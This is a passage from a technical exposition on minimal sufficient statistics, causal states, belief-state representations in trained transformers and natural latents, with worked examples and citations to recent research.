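For each of four families, the table groups the 16 binary strings of length four, putting strings together when their likelihood functions are proportional. Every string has positive probability in all four families. In a first-order Markov family, each symbol's probability depends only on the symbol before it.

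| Family | What the minimal statistic records | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent flips of one coin | Number of ones | 5 |
| First-order Markov, fair first symbol | Number of transitions of each type | 12 |
| First-order Markov, any probability for the first symbol | First symbol and number of transitions of each type | 14 |
| All distributions | The whole string | 16 |

In the family with 14 classes, the only strings that merge are 0010 with 0100 and 1011 with 1101. The strings in each pair start with the same symbol and contain the same transitions in a different order.

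Adding members to a family never makes the minimal statistic less detailed, because a summary that is sufficient for the larger family is also sufficient for any part of it. If neither of two families contains the other, neither minimal statistic has to determine the other. Suppose a human is certain that the last two of four coin flips are fair but suspects a bias in the first two, while an AI is certain that the first two are fair but suspects a bias in the last two. The human's minimal statistic is the number of heads in the first two flips, and the AI's is the number in the last two.

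Learners that make identical predictions can have different minimal statistics for their parameters. Alice's family has a coin for every bias, so her minimal statistic is the number of heads. Bob's urn is a single distribution with no unknown parameter, so a constant is sufficient for him. He still needs the number of heads to predict the next draw, but not to infer a parameter. The difference comes from the learners' sets of hypotheses, which cannot be determined from their predictions.

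Trained networks seem to encode the statistic appropriate to the family that generated their data. In *What Should Embeddings Embed?*, Zhang, Li and Griffiths (2024) trained three-layer transformers on sequences from several kinds of sources, then trained probes, mostly linear, on their embeddings. The probes recovered the sufficient statistics when the data came from a normal distribution with unknown mean and precision. When the source had hidden states or came from a discrete set of hypotheses, the probes recovered the posterior probabilities of those states or hypotheses.

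These embeddings were not minimal, however. After ten normally distributed readings, a probe could recover the tenth reading perfectly but the first nine only with considerable noise. The tenth reading is not a function of the sufficient statistics, so the embeddings contained more information than was needed to infer the parameters.

### Approximate sufficiency

The number of classes jumps from 5 to 14 however weak the dependence between symbols. Lucien Le Cam's deficiency, introduced in 1964, instead measures how much a summary loses. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. For a summary $T$, let $K$ be a rule, possibly random, that reconstructs data from the summary without knowing $\theta$. The deficiency is

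$$\delta_T=\inf_K\,\sup_\theta\,\|P_\theta TK-P_\theta\|_{TV},$$

where $P_\theta TK$ is the distribution of the reconstructed data. Akdemir (2025), in *Approximate Computation via Decision-Theoretic Simulability*, stresses the direction of this comparison. Anyone with the data can compute the summary, so the deficiency in the opposite direction is always zero and does not measure lost information.

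If some $K$ has error at most $\varepsilon$, then for any decision rule that uses the full data, there is a rule that uses only the summary and has an expected loss within $\varepsilon$ of the original rule's. This holds for every $\theta$ and every loss between 0 and 1.

Suppose a Markov chain generates four binary symbols. The first is a one with probability $p$, and each later symbol is a one with probability within 0.01 of $p$, whatever came before. There are three transitions, so the distribution of the whole string is within 0.03 of independent flips. Given the number of ones, placing them at random reconstructs independent flips exactly, so it reconstructs the Markov strings with an error of at most 0.06. An AI whose hypotheses are these Markov chains would have a minimal statistic with 14 classes, but it would lose little by using the five classes of a human who assumes independence,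 one for each possible number of ones.

Allowing error removes the guarantee of a smallest summary. In Akdemir's example, the data are two bits $(u,v)$, the parameter is the same pair, and the summary keeps only $u$. The best way to reconstruct the pair is to guess $v$ at random, so the deficiency is ½. A summary that keeps only $v$ has the same deficiency. A smallest summary with deficiency at most ½ would have to be computable from $u$ alone and from $v$ alone, so it would be constant. But a constant summary has deficiency ¾, so no smallest summary exists.

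The example also shows why success on one task is weak evidence of sufficiency, since $u$ alone predicts $u$ perfectly. Linear programming can compute the deficiency for finite probability tables, but the tables can be exponentially large.

One can instead require a summary to preserve performance on only one decision. *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control* (2026) cites a result of Sevetlidis from the same year that a coarsest summary exists if the best action is almost surely unique. Any summary that preserves performance must determine that action, and the action itself is enough to preserve performance. If actions tie for best, there may be no single coarsest summary. Suppose there are three possible observations. Action A is best after the first, action B is best after the third, and both are equally good after the second. A summary can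 group the second observation with either of the others, but merging all three fails to preserve performance.

Hayashi and Tan (2016), in *Minimum Rates of Approximate Sufficient Statistics*, compared the memory needed for exact and approximate summaries of $n$ independent observations with $d$ unknown parameters. For observations with finitely many values, an exact summary takes about $d\log_2 n$ bits, and an approximate one takes about half as many. For a million coin flips, that is about 20 bits and 10 bits. An approximate summary of $n$ flips needs only about $\sqrt n$ values, because the flips can't reliably distinguish biases that differ by much less than $1/\sqrt n$. Hayashi and Tan also proved that allowing a larger fixed error does not reduce the leading term, $\frac{d}{2}\log_2 n$.

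Hayashi and Tan's results cover smooth non-exponential families, provided the parameters lie in a bounded region and an efficient estimator exists. A family whose exact minimal statistic is the full sorted list of observations can therefore have a short approximate summary. However, Hayashi and Tan average the error over a prior, so their guarantee is weaker than a deficiency bound, which covers the worst parameter value.

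### The information bottleneck

The information bottleneck replaces exact sufficiency with a trade-off between two amounts of mutual information. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, state it for data $X$, a target $Y$ and a possibly random summary $T$ of $X$. The aim is to minimise $I(X;T)$ while keeping $I(Y;T)$ above a chosen threshold, usually by minimising

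$$I(X;T)-\beta\,I(Y;T).$$

A larger $\beta$ gives more weight to information about the target. At an optimum,

$$P(t\mid x)=\frac{P(t)}{Z(x)}\,\exp\!\big(-\beta\,D_{KL}(P_{Y\mid x}\,\|\,P_{Y\mid t})\big),$$

where the KL divergence is in natural-log units and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Each data point therefore tends to go to summary values that give similar predictions about $Y$.

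Let $Y$ be the bias of Alice's coin. A sequence of three flips has an entropy of 2.79 bits and carries 0.63 bits of information about $Y$. The number of heads has an entropy of 2 bits and carries the same 0.63 bits. Recording only whether heads came up at least twice takes 1 bit and keeps 0.43 bits of that information. The best summary depends on $\beta$ and on Alice's prior, and it may not be unique. If the target is the pair of fair bits $(u,v)$ and the threshold is one bit, keeping $u$ and keeping $v$ are equally good.

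*Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) points out that, for continuous data, minimising a statistic's mutual information with the data doesn't identify a minimal sufficient statistic. For example, the mean of several normally distributed readings and the full list of readings both have infinite mutual information with the data, so minimising it can't select the mean over the list.

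The same problem affects attempts to measure compression in trained networks. *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* reported that networks first fit their labels and then compress their inputs. But Goldfeld and Polyanskiy explain that a deterministic network with strictly increasing activation functions, such as tanh, generally loses no information about its input, so $I(X;T)$ is constant or infinite throughout training. The reported changes came from rounding the activations into bins, and they reflected how closely the activations for inputs with the same label clustered.

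### Minimal statistics for a single string

Algorithmic statistics avoids the choice of a family by describing a single string $x$. Let $K(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$. In *Algorithmic information theory* (2008), a finite set $S$ containing $x$ is optimal if

$$K(S)+\log_2|S|=K(x)$$

up to a constant. Describing the set and then the position of $x$ within it is then as short as describing $x$ directly. The shortest program for an optimal set is an algorithmic sufficient statistic, and it is minimal if no other optimal set has a shorter program.

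For a typical sequence $x$ of $n$ flips with $k$ heads, the set of all sequences with the same $n$ and $k$ is optimal, and its program needs only those two numbers. The set containing only $x$ is also optimal, but its program has to include all the random detail. If $x$ alternates between heads and tails, the larger set isn't optimal, because a short program can output $x$ directly. *Algorithmic Statistics* develops a similar theory with probability distributions in place of finite sets.

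The choice of programming language changes all these lengths by up to a constant, so the definition is precise only for long strings. According to *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic to any reasonable precision, even when given both $x$ and $K(x)$.

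## Causal states: the minimal summary of the past for prediction

A forecaster who knows the exact distribution of a process has no parameters to estimate but must still decide what to remember about the past. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, proved that there is a unique smallest summary of the past that is sufficient for prediction. They call the values of this summary causal states. They use "causal" only to mean that the states follow one another in a regular way, not to describe what would happen if someone intervened.

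### Pasts that give the same future

Take a process that produces one symbol from a finite alphabet at each step, with probabilities that do not change over time. Two pasts $x$ and $x'$ are equivalent if

$$P(w\mid x)=P(w\mid x')$$

for every finite string $w$, where $P(w\mid x)$ is the probability that the next symbols are $w$. A causal state is a class of equivalent pasts. The sticky coin, which repeats its previous face nine times in ten, has two causal states, "heads last" and "tails last". Independent flips of a coin with known bias have only one.

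The causal state is sufficient for prediction because all the pasts in a class give the same probabilities for the future. To see that it is minimal, let $R$ be any other sufficient function of the past. Then $P(w\mid x)=P(w\mid R(x))$ for every $w$ and almost every past $x$. There are only countably many strings $w$, so the exceptions together have probability zero. Outside them, $R(x)$ determines the whole list of probabilities, which identifies the causal state. The causal state is therefore a function of $R$, which makes it minimal and hence unique up to relabelling. A minimal sufficient statistic can fail to exist for an undominated family, but this cannot happen here because there is one distribution and a countable list of probabilities.

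Shalizi and Crutchfield use entropy in their own proof. If a summary lumped together pasts from two causal states, its distribution over futures would be an average of two different distributions, and averaging different distributions adds uncertainty. Every equally predictive $R$ therefore determines the causal state $S$, which gives

$$H(R)=H(S)+H(R\mid S)\ge H(S).$$

If $H(R)=H(S)$ and both are finite, then $H(R\mid S)=0$ and $R$ is a relabelling of $S$. Entropy therefore determines the summary up to relabelling here, although it usually does not. $H(S)$ is the statistical complexity of the process.

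A forecaster can also update the causal state without going back to the past. If the next symbol is $a$, then

$$P(w\mid xa)=\frac{P(aw\mid x)}{P(a\mid x)},$$

and both terms on the right are the same for every past in the current state. The states and the transitions between them form the *ε-machine* of the process. This updating depends on having compared futures of every length. In the endless repetition of 001, for example, the next symbol is 0 both after the 1 and after the first 0. Someone who merged these two situations would predict the next symbol correctly but would not know when to expect the 1.

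Causal states depend only on the distribution of the process, not on a learner's hypotheses. Alice's and Bob's minimal statistics for their parameters differ, but their causal states after $n$ flips are the same, one for each possible number of heads.

### The golden mean process

The golden mean process is a sequence of zeros and ones in which every 0 is followed by a 1, and after a 1 both symbols are equally likely. *Information Accessibility and Cryptic Processes* (2009) explains that the name comes from the number of allowed strings, which grows with each added symbol by a factor that approaches the golden ratio.

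There are two causal states, $A$ for pasts that end in 1 and $B$ for pasts that end in 0. The process enters $B$ on half of its visits to $A$ and always returns at once, so the states have probabilities ⅔ and ⅓. The statistical complexity is

$$H(S)=\log_2 3-\tfrac23\approx0.918\text{ bits}.$$

The past and the future share much less information than this. If the future starts with 0, the state must have been $A$. If it starts with 1, which has probability ⅔, the state was $A$ or $B$ with equal probability. Later symbols do not help, because the process is in $A$ after the 1 either way. Seeing the entire future therefore leaves an average of ⅔ of a bit of uncertainty about the state. The mutual information between past and future is $0.918-0.667$, or about 0.252 bits, and *Synchronization and Control in Intrinsic and Designed Computation* (2010) gives the same value.

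Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that the information shared between past and future never exceeds the statistical complexity, and that the two are equal only if the future determines the state. They are equal in the even process, in which ones come in runs of even length. This process also has two states with probabilities ⅔ and ⅓, but the number of ones before the next 0 is even from one state and odd from the other. The future therefore determines the state, and past and future share all 0.918 bits of the statistical complexity.

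### Small generators with infinitely many causal states

A *hidden Markov model* generates symbols from an unseen state. At each step it emits a symbol and either stays in its current state or moves to another, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. For example, a model might have two hidden states, $A$ and $B$. In $A$ it always emits 1, then stays or moves to $B$ with equal probability. In $B$ it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and returns to $A$, with equal probability.

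An observer who sees a 0 knows that the model is in $A$. After $n$ more 1s, the probability of $B$ is $n/(n+1)$, and the next symbol is 0 with probability $n/(2n+2)$. This probability is different for every $n$, so the process has infinitely many causal states. The entropy of the hidden state is 1 bit, and that of the causal state is about 2.71 bits.

An observer's probabilities for the hidden states form a *belief state*. If $\eta$ is the belief state written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(a)}$ is the matrix of probabilities for emitting $a$ while moving from one hidden state to another, then after seeing $a$ the new belief state is

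$$\eta'=\frac{\eta\,T^{(a)}}{\eta\,T^{(a)}\mathbf 1},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones. The belief state is always sufficient for predicting the future. It is the causal state if different belief states always give different futures, as they do in this example.

The number of belief states can even be uncountable. Mess3, a standard test case, has three hidden states and three symbols. *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026) uses settings in which the hidden state stays the same with probability 0.9 at each step, and the symbol matches the new state with probability 0.85. No symbol identifies the hidden state with certainty, and different histories keep leading to different beliefs. These beliefs form a fractal when plotted in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about each state.

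According to *Divergent Predictive States* (2021), the statistical complexity of a process with uncountably many such states is infinite. The ε-machine is still the smallest predictor in the sense that one can compute its state from any other sufficient summary, but its entropy no longer distinguishes simple processes from complicated ones. The paper proposes measuring how fast the entropy grows as one records the belief more precisely. If doubling the precision adds $d$ bits, $d$ is the statistical complexity dimension.

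### The smallest generator

Generating a process can take less memory than predicting it, because a generator's hidden state may contain information that nobody could obtain from the past. The minimality proof covers only functions of the past, so it does not apply to such a state.

Uniqueness also fails. The sticky coin needs at least two hidden states. These can record the last flip, or they can hold the next flip, chosen before it is shown. There are also choices in between. For example, one state can give heads with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05. After heads, the model enters the heads-favouring state with probability 17/18, and after tails it enters the other state with the same probability. The next flip then repeats the last one with probability 0.9, as required. A suitable model exists whenever one state gives heads with a probability from 0 to 0.1 and the other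 with a probability from 0.9 to 1. These models all have two states, but relabelling the states does not turn one model into another.

The generator with the fewest states can also differ from the one with the lowest state entropy. If a coin repeats its last face with probability 0.51, the causal state is still the last flip and has an entropy of 1 bit. A generator can instead toss a fair coin 98% of the time and copy the last face 2% of the time. It needs three hidden states, one for each possible next step ("toss", "copy heads" or "copy tails"), but their entropy is only 0.16 bits. *Prediction and Generation of Binary Markov Processes* (Ruebeck, James and colleagues, 2017) derives the minimal generator for every two-symbol process in which the next symbol depends only on the last. The generator takes one of three forms, depending on the probabilities. The paper finds that the gap between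 prediction and generation is largest when the symbols are nearly independent, as in the coin example.

### Quantum and linear models

Predictors can also use less memory than the ε-machine if their memory is quantum. Mile Gu and colleagues showed this in 2012. A quantum system can be in two states that no measurement reliably tells apart, and storing such a pair takes less than storing two distinct labels. For the golden mean process, the encoding is

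$$|A\rangle=\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,|1,A\rangle+\sqrt{\tfrac12}\,|0,B\rangle,\qquad |B\rangle=|1,A\rangle.$$

A measurement yields the next symbol, with the right probability, and the label of the next causal state, which the device then encodes in the same way. The two quantum states overlap because both causal states can emit a 1 and lead to $A$. The memory has an entropy of 0.55 bits, between the 0.252 bits that past and future share and the 0.918 bits of the classical predictor. The quantum model still uses the same two classes of pasts, so the partition into causal states stays canonical even though the memory needed to store it depends on the machine.

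The number of dimensions can shrink much further. *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) describes the Bloch Walk process, which a single quantum bit can generate but no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can. It also describes the Moon process, which a three-dimensional linear model can generate even though no finite-dimensional quantum system can.

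Such a model keeps the formula for updating beliefs but lets the vectors and matrices contain negative numbers, as long as every string still gets a valid probability. Its smallest possible dimension is the rank of a table with a row for each past string, a column for each future string, and the probability of the combined string in each cell. Any two linear models of the same process with that dimension are related by an invertible linear map, a form of uniqueness that hidden Markov models lack. For example, all the two-state generators for the sticky coin are the same linear model in different coordinates.

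### Agents that act

When an agent's actions influence what it sees, two histories are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future observations under every possible sequence of future actions. *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes* (2014) extends causal states to this case. *Predictive state representations*, which Michael Littman, Richard Sutton and Satinder Singh introduced in 2001, are the linear version. They describe the agent's situation by the probabilities of a few tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its probability is the chance of those observations if the agent takes those actions. With well-chosen tests, these probabilities determine the probability of every other test. In the two-state model above, which has no actions, one test is enough because the probability that the next symbol is 0 determines the belief state. Different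 sets of tests can work equally well, and a linear map converts the probabilities for one set into those for another.

An agent that only needs to maximize reward may need less information than full prediction requires. In a Markov decision process, the current state and the action determine the immediate reward and the probabilities of the next state. A *bisimulation* is a partition of the states into blocks such that, for every action, any two states in a block give the same reward and have the same probability of moving into each block. Merging all overlapping blocks of two bisimulations gives another bisimulation, so a finite process has a unique coarsest one. An algorithm can find it by grouping states by their reward for each action, then splitting blocks until all states in a block have the same transition probabilities into every block.

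This partition is canonical but fragile. Suppose an agent walks through a corridor of 100 rooms, one per step, and then stays in the last. If no room gives a reward, all the rooms form a single block. If the last room gives a reward of 0.001 per step, each room becomes its own block, because each is a different distance from the reward. Yet with a discount factor of 0.9, which reduces a reward's value by a tenth for each step of delay, no room has a value above 0.01. Small changes in dynamics can also split blocks. Two rooms that each lead to a rewarding room with probability 0.5 are equivalent, but not if one of the probabilities rises to 0.501. Causal states are fragile too. A fair coin has one, while a coin that repeats its last outcome with probability 0.51 has two, although its past and future share only 0.0003 bits of information.

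Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup responded in 2004 by replacing the partition with a distance,

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|r_a(s)-r_a(t)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P_a(s),P_a(t)\big)\Big).$$

Here $r_a$ is the reward for action $a$, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, and $W_d$ is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one next-state distribution into the other. The distance $d$ is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar, and it bounds the difference between their values. In the corridor it never exceeds 0.01. However, merging states within some tolerance of each other does not give a unique coarsest partition. With a tolerance of 0.001, room 99 can share a block with room 98 or room 100, but not both, because those two rooms are 0.0019 apart.

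The coarsest bisimulation also depends on the reward, so a change of goal can make it useless. The belief state is more detailed but can remain useful after such a change. Kim restates a standard result that an exact belief state is enough to compute optimal values for any reward defined on the hidden state, if the agent knows the transition, observation and reward models.

### Belief states in trained networks

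The theory describes the information an optimal predictor needs, and several groups have looked for this information in trained networks. A recurrent network carries only its hidden state forward, so if it predicts optimally, that state must contain the causal state. The argument is weaker for a transformer, which can attend to all earlier tokens in its context and could in principle recompute the information from them.

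Shai, Marzen and colleagues (*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, 2024) trained a transformer to predict the next symbol of Mess3. They used linear regression to map its residual stream, the vector that every layer reads and adds to, onto the correct belief states. A two-dimensional projection of the 64-dimensional activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled which beliefs were paired with which inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle.

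In Mess3, however, the next-symbol probabilities determine the belief state, so a network that represented only those probabilities would have passed the test. A harder test used a process that repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third bit recording whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, many with identical next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between belief states ($R^2=0.95$) much better than distances between next-symbol probabilities ($R^2=0.31$). A linear map could recover the belief states only from all the layers together. Optimal prediction doesn't require a linear representation of the belief states, since a transformer built by hand solves the task without one.

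Riechers and colleagues repeated the experiment with non-classical processes, using transformers and three kinds of recurrent network. In transformers and LSTMs (a recurrent design), they compared the angles between belief vectors recovered from the activations with the correct angles. $R^2$ was between 0.99 and 1 for Mess3, Bloch Walk and Moon. Classical approximations that used the last three symbols reached only 0.42 to 0.56 on Bloch Walk and 0.36 on Moon. The networks' activations are vectors of real numbers, so without being physically quantum they can hold the state of any linear model of moderate size, including one that no finite classical generator could match. These results fit the minimal linear model better than the minimal hidden Markov model to which Shai and colleagues had linked the geometry, because Bloch Walk and Moon have no finite hidden Markov model.

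A successful probe shows that a network contains the belief state, but not that it has discarded everything else. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) defines a belief state as any function of the history that is sufficient for the future, which would include the complete history. Behavioural tests show how well a network predicts, but not how it represents the process. For example, in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025), the uncertainty of a transformer with 2.68 million parameters matched that of exact Bayesian inference on hidden Markov models to within 0.000075 bits on average, up to the sequence length used in training.

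In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) report stronger evidence of compression. They ran three Mess3 and two Bloch Walk processes side by side and combined their outputs into one of 432 tokens, so the network never saw the five parts separately. A belief about the whole system varies in 242 dimensions, but because the parts are independent, five separate two-dimensional beliefs contain the same information. Eleven dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the trained transformer's activations, close to the 10 of the separate beliefs and far from the 135 that the joint representation would need. This contradicts the 2024 work's expectation that an optimal network needs as many dimensions as the smallest generator has states.

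The same experiment shows that information alone does not determine the representation, since the joint and separate versions can each be computed from the other. Networks may also learn a compact summary rather than a sufficient one. Replacing some tokens with random ones made beliefs about the parts correlated, and the separate version lost predictive information. The transformers' representations still collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps, and with enough noise they later expanded again.

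*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split when the parts influence each other. The data came from two simulated agents, each responding to the other's actions. An observer who sees all the actions can keep separate beliefs about the two agents, because neither agent's memory affects the other except through those actions. Linear probes recovered both beliefs from the network with $R^2$ of at least 0.992. Replacing the belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence moved the network's predictions about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the altered belief. This intervention did not work for some other processes. The paper also proves that every joint process of two sequences can be written as a loop between two such agents, so the existence of such a split is not evidence that two agents produced the process.

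All these networks were small and trained on the process in question. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead gave six openly available language models, with up to 9 billion parameters, sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. They designed 30 of these processes for the study, so the training data is unlikely to have included them. The best probes for each combination of model and process recovered the belief states with $R^2$ between 0.83 and 0.99. These values are high partly because the probes are flexible. Activations from sequences with only short-range structure also gave high values for most kinds of process. A better test is whether the activations contain more information about the belief state than the next-letter probabilities do. They did for two of the four families of process, and for a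 third it depended on the settings. In Mess3, this test cannot distinguish the belief state from the next-letter probabilities.

Replacing the belief state at the last ten positions shifted the models' predictions towards those of the new belief, while inserting a random belief did not. But the predictions fell short of optimal. The main model, Qwen3.5-9B, typically predicted about as well as a forecaster who remembers only the last three to five letters. Balcells and colleagues leave open whether the models use belief information beyond the next-letter probabilities to predict later letters, which is what a causal state is for.

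## Natural latents: variables that mediate and are redundant

A causal state summarises the past in order to predict the future. When two parts of the world are treated symmetrically, a latent can account for the dependence between them, or it can be determined from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell study latents that meet both conditions. When such a latent exists, it is canonical for those two parts.

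### Mediators and redunds

Let $X_1,\dots,X_n$ be the observables. A latent $\Lambda$ is a *mediator* if the observables are independent given its value:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid\lambda)=\prod_i P(x_i\mid\lambda).$$

The bias of a die mediates between its rolls. A mediator can carry irrelevant detail, so the bias together with tomorrow's rainfall is also a mediator. Either of two observables mediates between them, since $X_1$ cannot vary with $X_2$ once the value of $X_1$ is given.

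A latent $\Lambda'$ is a *redund* if each observable alone determines it, meaning that there are functions $f_i$ such that $\Lambda'=f_i(X_i)$ with probability one for each $i$. Wentworth and Lorell's example is the colour of a bike in a photograph, which any small patch of the bike shows. A redund can leave out almost anything, and a constant always qualifies.

A *natural latent* is both a mediator and a redund. For example, if two cameras each film two coin flips and have one flip in common, that flip is a natural latent between the recordings. A looser, stochastic version of redundancy matters mainly for approximation.

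Alice's coin is a less obvious example. Suppose she watches infinitely many flips and treats the odd-numbered and even-numbered flips as two observables. The observables are independent given the bias, and the fraction of heads in each converges to the bias, so either one determines it. The bias is therefore a natural latent. With finitely many flips, neither observable determines the bias exactly, so the bias still mediates between them but is no longer redundant.

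### Every mediator determines every redund

Wentworth and Lorell's main theorem is that if $\Lambda$ is a mediator and $\Lambda'$ is a redund over the same observables, then $\Lambda'$ is a function of $\Lambda$. They picture the mediator as the only route for information between the observables, so anything that shows up in full on both sides must have passed through it.

To prove the theorem, fix a value $\lambda$ of the mediator. Given $\lambda$, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are independent, and so are $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$. But these two are equal with probability one, since both are $\Lambda'$. If $\Lambda'$ has the value $v$ with probability $q$ given $\lambda$, then both functions have the value $v$ with probability $q$, and independence gives $q=q^2$. So $q$ is 0 or 1, and $\Lambda'$ has only one possible value for each $\lambda$. (The same argument works for continuous latents, with events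 in place of single values.)

The proof works with two observables but not with one. With a single observable, a constant counts as a mediator and the observable is its own redund, but the constant does not determine the observable.

*Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* proves the theorem with entropies, which also covers imperfect mediators and redunds. The uncertainty about $\Lambda'$ given $\Lambda$ splits into two parts:

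$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)=I(\Lambda';X_1\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1,\Lambda).$$

The last term is at most $H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)$. The information term can only grow if $X_2$ joins $\Lambda'$, which makes it $I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+I(\Lambda';X_1\mid X_2,\Lambda)$, and the second part of that sum is at most $H(\Lambda'\mid X_2)$. Hence

$$H(\Lambda'\mid\Lambda)\le I(X_1;X_2\mid\Lambda)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_1)+H(\Lambda'\mid X_2).$$

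For an exact mediator and an exact redund, all three terms on the right are zero.

Both proofs assume that $\Lambda$ and $\Lambda'$ have a joint distribution, which may seem suspect if they come from different agents' models. An exact redund avoids the problem because it is a function of $X_1$, so one can compute it within any model of the observables. The post also suggests removing the need for a joint distribution by replacing entropy with the Kolmogorov complexity of particular values.

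### The smallest mediator and the largest redund

A natural latent $\Lambda$ is a redund, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also a mediator, so it determines every redund, which makes it the largest redund. Two natural latents over the same observables therefore determine each other and differ only in their labels.

For two observables, the converse holds. The smallest mediator is a function of every mediator, including each of $X_1$ and $X_2$, so it is a redund and therefore a natural latent.

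With three observables the converse fails. *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (Karakasis and Saad, 2026) describes an example that reduces to three independent fair bits $U$, $V$ and $T$, with the observables $(U,V)$, $(V,T)$ and $(T,U)$. Each pair of observables has one bit in common, which is a natural latent for that pair. A mediator for all three observables also mediates between each pair, so it must determine all three bits. The triple $(U,V,T)$ is a mediator, and therefore the smallest one. But no single observable contains all three bits, and the only redund over all three observables is a constant, so they have no natural latent. It seems more informative to describe the smallest mediator as three latents, one for each pair, as condensation does.

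Wentworth and Lorell expect many kinds of learner to converge on natural latents, though they offer this as an intuition rather than a theorem about training. They reason that a system that must predict some observables from others through a narrow channel would benefit from the smallest mediator, and a system that must not rely on any one input would benefit from the largest redund.

### Translating between two agents

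Suppose Alice and Bob have models that give the observables $X_1$ and $X_2$ the same joint distribution. Alice's model has a latent $\Lambda^A$, Bob's has a latent $\Lambda^B$, and each latent is a mediator in its own model. Wentworth and Lorell prove that $\Lambda^A$ is natural if and only if it is a function of $\Lambda^B$ for every mediator $\Lambda^B$ Bob might use.

If $\Lambda^A$ is natural, it is a redund, so Bob's mediator determines it. Conversely, suppose the guarantee holds. Bob could use $X_1$ as his latent, because it is a mediator and does not change his predictions, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_1$. He could also use $X_2$, so $\Lambda^A$ must be a function of $X_2$ too. It is therefore a redund, and since it is a mediator by assumption, it is natural.

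The second half of the proof requires the guarantee to cover every latent Bob might use. Otherwise, Bob might happen to use the same latent as Alice, and translation would be trivial even if that latent weren't natural.

The theorem must also assume that Alice's latent is a mediator. As a reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post pointed out, a constant is a function of any latent Bob could have, but it explains nothing. Without this assumption, Alice's guarantee holds exactly when her latent is a redund.

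This weaker version is useful because it places different requirements on the two agents. If a human concept is a redund and an AI's latent is a mediator, the concept is a function of the AI's latent. Another reader suggested that the AI could then observe the relevant part of the world, and people could in principle work out the value of their concept from the AI's latent without seeing the observations. The reader added that people often care about things that ordinary sensor readings do not determine, even approximately.

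The agents must make the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, but they can disagree about everything else. The independence has to hold only in their own models, so neither agent needs to be right about the world. However, the agreement has to be exact, and Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that small differences in the predictions can break the result. This makes the result less useful for an AI that predicts slightly better than people do, which is perhaps the case where a translation would be most valuable.

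**An agreed split.** The natural latent depends on how the agents divide the data into observables. Let $A$ and $C$ be independent fair bits, and let $B$ be a copy of $A$ and $D$ a copy of $C$. If the observables are $(A,C)$ and $(B,D)$, the natural latent is the pair $(A,C)$, which holds two bits. If the observables are $(A,B)$ and $(C,D)$, the two are independent and the natural latent is a constant. Wentworth and Lorell usually have in mind observables at different places or times. One criticism in a review of their earlier account of the theory is that it does not explain how to pick such variables out of a general stream of data.

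Bob's latent is guaranteed to contain Alice's only if it fully mediates between $X_1$ and $X_2$, meaning that it explains all the dependence between them. A constant latent, for example, determines nothing. Some predictors without an explicit latent still meet this condition. If a network reads $X_1$ and then predicts $X_2$ as well as possible from its memory alone, that memory must contain the causal state. $X_1$ and $X_2$ are therefore independent given the memory, and the memory determines every redund.

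Even with all three assumptions, the theorem guarantees only that a function exists. The function may be hard to compute, and because $\Lambda^B$ stands for all of Bob's latents, Alice's concept need not correspond to any one of them. The same review describes a hypothetical learner with a lot of computing power that replaces the concept "tree" with a complete classification of kinds of tree. Its model still determines whether something is a tree, but a researcher searching its internal variables might not find one that represents trees.

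### When an exact natural latent exists

Two observables always have a largest redund. If the variables have finitely many values, we can find it by drawing a graph with the values of $X_1$ on one side and the values of $X_2$ on the other, and connecting two values if they can occur together. A redund must have the same value at both ends of every connection, so it is constant on each connected component. The label of the component is itself a redund, so it is the largest one. Wang, Ishwar and Rane (2014), in *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives*, call it the common part of $X_1$ and $X_2$.

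A natural latent must be the largest redund, which is the common part, so one exists exactly when the common part is a mediator. In Wentworth and Lorell's terms, the observables must satisfy a deterministic constraint $f_1(X_1)=f_2(X_2)$ and be independent given the shared value of $f_1(X_1)$ and $f_2(X_2)$.

In Karakasis and Saad's example of a common part, two systems label road users at the same junction. One system's "car" covers the other's "sedan" and "SUV", and the finest classification that both can compute has the classes "light vehicle", "heavy vehicle" and "person". This classification is a natural latent only if the systems' finer labels are independent within each class. Suppose one system also distinguishes buses from lorries and the other distinguishes long vehicles from short ones. If buses tend to be longer than lorries, the labels are dependent within the "heavy vehicle"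 class, and no natural latent exists.

Minimal sufficient fields exist far more often than minimal mediators, because the intersection of two sufficient fields is sufficient when both contain the family's null events. The intersection of two mediators may not be a mediator. For example, $X_1$ and $X_2$ are both mediators, but their common part, the information they have in common, may not be.

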